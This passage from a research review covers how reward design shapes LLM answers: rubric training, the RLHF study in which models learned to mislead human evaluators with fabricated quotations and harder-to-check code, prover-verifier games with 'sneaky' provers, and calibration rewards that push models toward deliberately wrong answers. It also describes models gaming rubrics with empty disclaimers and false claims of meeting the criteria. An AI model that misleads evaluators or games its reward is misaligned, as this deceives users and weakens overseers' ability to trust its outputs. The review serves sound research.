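To find out whether the rubric score reflected quality, the researchers compared the final model from the medical run with the strong judge to the model before training, on 500 questions. The same three panel models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

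| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters on average. Training with the weak judge reduced overall quality roughly twice as much as training with the strong one. The decline under the strong judge can't be mainly due to misreading the rubric, because the frontier models also preferred the trained model's answers when they applied it.

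The judges without a rubric still had instructions, which asked them to rate the five qualities above the last row of the table, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, so a judge with different instructions might have found a smaller decline. The reversal was also much milder on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. Among the 718 questions where both ways of judging gave a clear winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57%.

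*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria concern whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

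Two judges without a rubric also chose the untrained model's medical answers more often, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answers almost every time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's 90% of the time. Verdicts without a rubric can therefore depend heavily on the judge, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the true quality of the answers.

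### Criteria of presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encourage the model to add material. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics into presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and absence criteria, which require it to avoid something, such as errors. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. The next table shows how often the answers met each type before and after training with the strong judge.

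| What the criterion concerns | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Presence* | | | |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| *Absence* | | | |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
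| Nothing forbidden, such as invented facts | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The model improved most on disclaimers, by 35 percentage points. When each gain is multiplied by its weight, disclaimers account for about 2.9 of the 13.5 points by which the total score rose. That is more than a fifth of the improvement, although disclaimers carried less than a tenth of the weight. This fits the guess, drawn from the CHERRL experiments, that models would easily learn to add caveats. A specific medical fact is harder to add because the model has to know it.

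Some of the added disclaimers may have mattered, since the untrained model met only a quarter of the criteria that asked for one. But the researchers' example is a criterion requiring advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action, which a model can satisfy with the same sentence in almost any medical answer. The judges' safety ratings also fell slightly, although the instructions for those ratings mention appropriate caveats and missing warnings. The ratings had little room to rise, and new errors may have offset the benefit of the warnings. Still, the ratings provide no evidence that more than doubling the disclaimers made the answers safer.

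The style criteria, which carried more weight than disclaimers, included clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand. The trained model met these criteria slightly more often, but its conciseness rating fell by almost three points. An answer written in plain words can still be so long that readers struggle to find what they need.

These figures are the most direct published evidence of how rubric training affects caveats, but they measure only whether judges found the disclaimers a rubric asked for. A model could meet every disclaimer criterion while stating its individual claims more firmly than before. No study appears to have counted the hedges in answers before and after rubric training and checked whether they were attached to the doubtful claims.

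### Missing penalties or a bad sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that it is much easier for a rubric to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it might be misleading, bloated or overconfident. Training on such a list encourages a model to add material and does little to encourage it to leave anything out. They also followed individual questions through training and found that as answers met more presence criteria, which ask for something to be included, they tended to become longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), while the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The pattern was much the same for disclaimers alone. The extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from making more claims, and more disclaimers were not associated with a lower error rate.

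The researchers caution that this evidence is correlational. Length, disclaimers and the number of claims all grew during training, so they would be correlated whether or not one caused another. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. Retraining with different weights or added penalties would test the explanation more directly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports some experiments of this sort and blames the weighted sum. In a sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the loss with several easy points. To check the incentive before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test changed it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it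 by only 0.9. (A paraphrase with the same meaning moved it by about one point.)

They then retrained the model with the same criteria but combined them differently. When an answer earned credit for a group of criteria only if it met all of them, the model's score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. It rose to 36.7 when the judge instead read the whole list and gave one overall score. Making the answers 42% shorter raised the model's score only to 27.1, so length alone was not the main problem.

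This is good evidence that summing the criterion scores causes some of the loss. But the untrained model scored 54.1, so these changes recovered only about a third of the loss, and the paper's claim that the criteria themselves are not to blame goes too far. The unnecessary test lost no points because no criterion penalized it, which is the kind of gap Mahmoud and colleagues describe. The two explanations are compatible. When scores are summed, a blanket caveat can earn back points lost on a poor answer, and without a penalty for empty caveats, adding one loses no points.

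The effect also varied by subject. The corresponding score fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers could not explain the rise. Results from medical rubrics, which contain unusually many disclaimers, may therefore not apply to other uses.

### Rubrics that reward directness

A model can also earn credit by describing its answer favourably. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained with a rubric increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. After 600 steps, all eight of its answers received full marks on 41% of the questions, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between those answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) attributes a gap between training reward and independently judged quality to template-like shortcuts. A model rewarded for hedging might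 write that it has carefully considered the limits of the evidence and then state a doubtful date as fact.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to prevent such behaviour when it trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025. For open-ended questions, where no test can establish the right answer, the model compared pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics. One group of criteria favoured clear, relevant and direct answers. Another group, meant to stop reward hacking, ruled out opening praise for the user and explanations of why the answer was good. Moonshot used a separate check to catch false claims in answers that instructions had been followed.

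The rules against self-assessment also covered disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot warned that its rubrics could therefore favour confident answers to ambiguous questions, and that the model might sometimes overstate its certainty. Moonshot predicted this from the wording of the rules rather than measuring it in the model.

On the lighthouse question, such rules would remove the blanket hedge, as intended. But they would also count against the specific hedge, because "I'm not sure of the exact year" is a remark about the speaker's own reliability. The plain statement would score highest even though it has a 40% chance of being wrong.

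## Training answers to convince an evaluator or to be checked by one

Rules about wording, like Moonshot's, tend to penalize good hedges along with bad ones. A developer could instead ask evaluators only whether each answer is right. Training would then not reward headings and caveats in themselves, but it would reward anything that convinces an evaluator that the answer is right. Clear presentation, such as numbered steps, may let an evaluator check a calculation and find it correct, or it may make a wrong result look so careful that she doesn't check it.

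### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that had to pass a set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

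For the reading task, they trained Llama 2 7B against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind and one trained on general preferences collected on LMArena. For programming, they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate their human evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The correlation between the verdicts and true correctness was 0.49.

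Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each argument, with the passage in front of them. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
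|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, and it fell by 1.8 points with general preferences. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

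Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the readers in the first row did worse than chance after the model was trained. They had done only a little better than chance before, since hardly anyone can read 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, in three minutes. Neither the readers nor the students tried less hard after the model was trained. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

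In the reading task, training made the arguments for wrong answers more coherent. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the wrong answer easier to detect. After training, it kept to one answer and supported it with more convincing fabrications. In an argument about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

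In the programming task, the wrong answers became less clear after training. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one example, the untrained model's mistake was easy to spot because it was in a short function. The trained model's program had no such function, so the evaluator relied on writing tests, all of which the program passed. However, it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Training for approval therefore favoured clarity only where it helped persuade the evaluator.

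Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which raised accuracy. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, because the reward did not depend on the arguments.

### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report what they consider major bugs in the code behind these experiments. In the reading task, the reward models scored each argument without access to the passage, and the model in training received only about the first 482 tokens of it. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and in 86 to 88% of cases it judged that the shortened version lacked enough information to settle the question.

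Under these conditions the model could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it anyway, so there was almost nothing left to reward except a persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the version that used general preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign of the original effect.

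This is strong evidence that the original experiment didn't represent ordinary training, but it doesn't show what caused the effect. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. Yet when they removed most of the passage again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling. The new model or the new prompts apparently prevented the fall, which was small in the original experiment. A model whose accuracy stays at chance can still become more convincing. Testing whether that happened would require human evaluators, and the re-examination used none.

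The evidence on programming is less clear. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has repeated the training without them. Even if the model could read the whole problem, rewarding programs for passing the two easiest tests would favour programs that pass easy tests.

The original researchers reject the word "bugs". They reply that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long passage either. They add that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they never rewarded the model for deceiving people. They maintain that the deception was unintended, though they accept that the line between intended and unintended is debatable.

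Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the inputs to the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so readers would probably have assumed the table was abbreviated.

Human evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after training, and no one has found a fault in how Wen and colleagues measured this. But the results now show what can happen when the reward contains little information about the truth, rather than that well-built training has this effect. In a reading task, a developer can fix that by supplying the passage. For a question like the one about the lighthouse, there may be no passage to supply, and a rater who can't look up the date is in much the same position as those reward models. Chandna and colleagues also accept that, in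 general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Rewarding answers that can be checked

An answer is convincing if an evaluator accepts it, and checkable if she would also have noticed if it were wrong. Her approval of a right answer doesn't show that it was checkable, because she might have approved a wrong one just as readily. To measure checkability, one also has to show her wrong answers, preferably ones designed to fool her.

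Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, turned this idea into a training method at OpenAI. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. Ideally, the pair meets two conditions:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
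- Soundness: the verifier rejects all wrong solutions, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

The researchers wanted such a method because rewarding correct answers alone had made solutions harder to follow. As training went on, the model solved each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, though its final answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

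Training alternates between the two models over several rounds. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then learns to get higher scores from this verifier. It is instructed to be either helpful, writing correct and convincing solutions, or sneaky, writing wrong but convincing ones. The next verifier's training includes the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round usually fails in the next.

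The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem in each role. Its reward for a solution depends on V′, the verifier's score for that solution minus the average score of the whole batch:

reward = c × h × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A helpful solution that scores 2 points above average gets a reward of 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The helpful role is therefore rewarded for being convincing only when its answer is right. An ordinary reward model would give the same solution the same reward in both cases.

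Solutions become clearer under this reward because a small verifier can follow clear ones more reliably, although no part of the reward measures whether a solution looks clear. In one problem, the prover had to find the age of Shawna's father, starting from Aliya's age. Before the game, it wrote two terse lines. After five rounds, it stated each fact from the problem before using it and then showed each calculation.

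Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game where the verifier moves first, a stable outcome exists exactly when completeness and soundness can both be achieved. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any mapping from problems to solutions. No real model can do this, so the proof justifies the design but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

### Two ways the game can fail

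The researchers also tried rewarding the prover with the verifier's score alone. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then retrained the verifier on the results. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit over the rounds, but a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. Training a rater on its past mistakes may therefore make it harder to exploit without making the answers easier for people to check.

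Another version, which gave the prover the verifier's score when its answer suited its role and a fixed penalty when it did not, failed because of style. The helpful and sneaky solutions appear to have developed recognisably different styles. Since most helpful solutions were right and most sneaky ones wrong, a verifier could do well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. Reward models that rely on length or lists have the same weakness, but here the training itself creates the correlation between style and correctness. In the version described above, by contrast, a small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance by the last.

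The game's success also depended on the verifier's size. It worked with verifiers whose initial training used about 0.1% to 1.6% as much computing power as the prover's. At 0.01%, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and people found the solutions hard to judge. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check anything, and that the prover can too easily predict the errors of a very similar one, but they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the failures.

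### What the game did for people

In the main human study, 75 people judged solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. The researchers excluded four whose verdicts were no better than chance, and balanced right and wrong solutions, so approving everything would not have helped. As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

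The method preserved people's ability to check solutions but did not improve it. The prover also gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall researchers call the legibility tax. Some of this shortfall may be avoidable, because the model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text.

How well people resist a sneaky prover is less certain. In the pilot study, ten people became worse at spotting its errors from round to round, even as the verifiers became harder to fool. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so the order may have affected the results. Fatigue could have contributed to the decline, although practice should have helped them improve. If the decline is real, a model trained to fool a small verifier also learns to fool people, and people may still be fooled even when the verifier is robust.

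### Why the method needs known answers

The game uses the correct answer both to provide the verifier's training labels and to determine c in the prover's reward. Without it, a developer would have to rely on the verifier's score, which measures how convincing a solution is. Kirchner and colleagues therefore expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are hard or expensive to get. They suggest that a model trained on subjects with known answers might also write checkable answers in other subjects, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

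A known answer is not always enough, because the model's answer also has to contain something the verifier can check. A verifier can find the faulty step in a calculation by reading it. If an answer merely states that the lighthouse switched to electric light in 1934, even a good verifier has only the date to examine. An answer that quoted the lighthouse keeper's log would be checkable if the verifier could read the log. Otherwise a model could invent the quotation, as happened in the reading task.

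### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this on school mathematics. They trained a solver only for correctness, then left it unchanged while a second model, the translator, played the prover-verifier game. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

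The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator's versions got 56.9% right, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The same base model, Llama 2 7B, got only 22.3% right when it played a version of the ordinary game. That is a much larger legibility tax than in OpenAI's experiment, where, by Kim and Lee's account, accuracy was about 60% with the game and 80% without it. They acknowledge that the model may have done badly in their version of the game partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

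The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them better. They may not have been easier to judge, because the translator had to be faithful to the solver's answer even when it was wrong, which was 43% of the time. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both roles then amount to tricking the verifier. Their reward penalises convincing presentations of wrong answers, but it penalises unconvincing ones more. A version that scores below average receives a fixed penalty of 2, while one that scores above average receives a penalty equal to its standardised score, which is always below 2 with four attempts per problem.

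Researchers also disagree about what legibility means. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts Kirchner's definition, which depends on whether a weak verifier can catch bad answers, with two from 2025. One is based on whether a person could read and follow a model's reasoning, as judged by an AI standing in for that person. The other is based on people's judgments of whether the reasoning is interpretable. The paper objects that such definitions rely on strong language models or people as judges, which may limit their use when the checker is weaker than the model or the budget for checking is small. It also points out that reasoning can be coherent at each point and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in. A developer who rewarded reasoning for being easy to follow would again be scoring perceived clarity.

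### Checkable answers and honest doubt

Neither form of the game directly rewards a model for showing how sure it is. Suppose a helpful prover has a 60% chance of being right, and the verifier can't tell whether it is. In OpenAI's version, the expected reward for any solution that scores above average is

0.6 × V′ − 0.4 × V′ = 0.2 × V′

If the solution scores 2 points above average without a hedge and 1 point above with one, the prover's expected reward is 0.4 without the hedge and 0.2 with it. The prover does better without the hedge whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as for the rater who looked up every date and picked the better answer. A verifier might well score hedged solutions lower, since models that hedge appropriately do so more often when they are wrong. The experiments did not measure hedging, so it is unknown whether the provers learned to leave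 hedges out.

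## Rewards that tie expressed confidence to accuracy

Developers who know the correct answers can also use them to score a model's stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence, such as 60%, and the reward depends on that number and on whether the answer is correct. Raters don't score the wording, so their dislike of hedges can't affect the reward.

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

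The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (q − a)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose the claim is fixed and has a probability p of being true. The expected score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

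The model can't change p(1 − p) without changing its claim, but it can reduce the other term to zero by setting q equal to p. If it is 60% likely to be right about 1934, saying "60%" gives an expected score of 0.24, saying "90%" gives 0.33, and claiming certainty gives 0.40. Understating its confidence also worsens the score, though saying "50%" raises it only to 0.25.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting an honest confidence always gives the best expected score. Some rules that look reasonable are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference between q and a, without squaring, a model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 for saying "60%" and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Under that rule, it should claim certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong, just as the prover in OpenAI's game did better to drop its hedge when its chance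 of being right was above 50%.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The following three invented models are all perfectly calibrated, yet their scores differ widely.

| Model | What it does | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" | 0.21 |
| Discriminating | Says "90%" on half its answers and "50%" on the rest, and is right at those rates | 0.17 |
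| Evasive | Makes only claims that are 99% certain to be true, and says "99%" | 0.01 |

The uniform and discriminating models are both right 70% of the time, but the discriminating model scores better because it is more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right. For any calibrated model with overall accuracy A, the average Brier score is A(1 − A) minus the variance of its stated confidence. The discriminating model's confidence is always 0.2 above or below 0.7, so its variance is 0.04, which is the difference between the uniform model's score of 0.21 and the discriminating model's 0.17.

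The evasive model gets by far the best score while giving almost no information. When asked about the lighthouse, it replies that the change happened in the twentieth century. The reply is true and the confidence is honest, so there is nothing to penalise. A calibrated answer can therefore be uninformative. Another proper scoring rule wouldn't help, because such rules depend only on a claim's truth and the confidence attached to it, not on how informative the claim is.

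The question has to specify how precise the claim must be. If it asks for a year and the grader marks every answer without one as wrong, an evasive reply can no longer succeed. But the model can still get a perfect Brier score by naming a year that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

### Adding a reward for correct answers

To prevent this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with an ordinary reward for being right:

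reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − (q − a)²

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its confidence in that answer honestly. Answering 1934 with 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The formula also makes it more important to grade answers against the specific question asked. If the grader accepted any true statement, the evasive reply about the twentieth century would receive 0.98.

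Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so vague replies were marked wrong. They also tested the trained models on six other sets of questions.

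The table compares their method with training on correctness alone. In one row, a separate model estimates the confidence of the model trained on correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
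| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, a model could achieve much of that improvement without distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. If it was right 62.1% of the time and always gave 62% confidence, its calibration error would be almost zero and its Brier score would be 0.24, not far from the 0.21 in the table. The trained model did somewhat better. When a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, it gave the correct answer higher confidence about 69% of the time. After training on correctness alone, that figure was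 50%, the same as chance, and the Brier score equalled the error rate, as it would if the model had given 100% confidence every time.

The calibration error of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. In mathematics, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate confidence model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

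Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than changing the instructions did. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

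In all these experiments, the model gives its confidence as a number in a separate field. The results do not show whether a model trained this way would also write "probably" in the right places in ordinary prose.

### When models give up on hard questions

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which combinations encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier part counts double, for example, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes

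p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This expected reward is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. A logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for confident errors has no limit. Combined with the same reward for correctness, it makes a deliberately wrong answer the better choice when p is below about 65%. A model that was 60% sure of 1934 would receive −0.07 on average for giving that answer and reporting its true confidence.

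Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B and two other small models. The next table shows the Qwen model's accuracy on questions much like those in Damani's experiment.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

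With the double Brier penalty, the number of questions the model answered correctly fell by about a sixth for easy questions and by more than half for hard ones. By the end of training it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the researchers trained on a Brier or logarithmic score alone, with no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset.

The theory predicts when a model has a reason to give up, but not how often it will do so. On one set of mathematics problems, the double penalty made almost no difference. On another, accuracy fell from between 39% and 53% to nearly zero, even though the model must have had a better than even chance of solving some of those problems. Perhaps it learned to give up in general before it learned to tell which ones it was likely to solve.

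### Scoring the forecasts of readers

Most answers contain many claims, and few assistants attach a confidence percentage to each one. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) bases the model's reward on how well a reader can forecast the answers to related questions after reading the model's text.

This approach can penalise vagueness because the question is about the subject rather than the model's own claim. Suppose a reader assigns a probability to each year the lighthouse might have switched to electric light, and the score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave the true year. After reading the specific hedge, she gives 60% to 1934 and divides the rest equally among 1933, 1935 and 1936. If those probabilities are correct, her expected score is −1.11. After reading the blanket hedge, she gives 90% to 1934 and divides the rest equally among the same three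 years, which lowers her expected score to −1.42. The vague answer leaves her with about 1% for each year of the century, for a score of −4.61. The specific hedge scores best because it gives her the most useful information and the right amount of doubt.

Collecting human forecasts for every training example would be expensive, so the researchers trained the model with cheaper substitutes. They report that the resulting texts still improved the calibration of real people's forecasts. Accuracy was comparable to or better than that of models trained for factuality. The improvement carried over to scientific questions. Simulated readers also found calibrated claims in the model's biographies, although it had not trained on that task.

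The choice of questions and simulated reader still determines what such a model learns. Training doesn't reward the model for being careful about details that the questions never cover. If the simulated reader interprets "probably" as a different percentage than people do, the model will learn to use words that misstate its confidence to human readers.

Developers who have a reward model but no answer key can try to correct the model's preference for high stated confidence. Leng and colleagues propose two ways to do this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). One includes explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training data, so that it learns to connect confidence with the quality of the response. The other adjusts each reward during training according to how far it lies from a running average of past rewards. They report that both methods reduced calibration error while performance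 stayed close to that of standard training. But both rely on a reward model to judge quality, so if it overrates a persuasive false answer, a policy could learn to be confident in that answer.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Developers also compare models on public tests, whose scoring can favour overconfidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They say the errors begin in pretraining, because a model has no pattern from which to infer an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. They estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

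Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. A student graded this way would write "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", even if they were sure only of the season.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Even there, an admission of ignorance might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

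They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, an error costs 1 point, and a model that is 60% sure of 1934 should answer. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

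This proposal is closely related to Damani's reward. Suppose a model states a confidence c instead of learning the threshold in advance. The grader treats it as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above. If the grader averages the scores with a weight of 2(1 − t) for each threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c², as in Damani's formula. Tan and colleagues prove a general version of this connection. They also found that different weights made models more or less confident, so the choice of weights determines which kind of error matters more.

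The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is sound, but it is less clear how much of the overconfidence in real models the argument explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument without testing it. In Damani's experiment, training on correctness worsened calibration on the other datasets, which is consistent with the argument. But the model was already badly overconfident before that training, with a calibration error of 0.53 on the main task, so right-or-wrong rewards can't have been the only cause. Another possible cause is that raters dislike hedges, and changing the benchmarks would not remove that preference.

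### Stating the penalty

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers compared four models' ordinary answers with those produced using a simple consistency check. Each model answered each question twice, and the system replied "I don't know" if the model judged its two answers inconsistent.

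| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with check | Accuracy minus errors, ordinary | Accuracy minus errors, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5% | 28% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7% | 14% |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it raised their scores when the scoring deducted a point for each error.

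The researchers also stated the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The check then improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. The gain without a penalty came from a different prompt, which picked the better of two answers, because abstaining made no sense there. The models remained overconfident even when told the penalty. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to everything.

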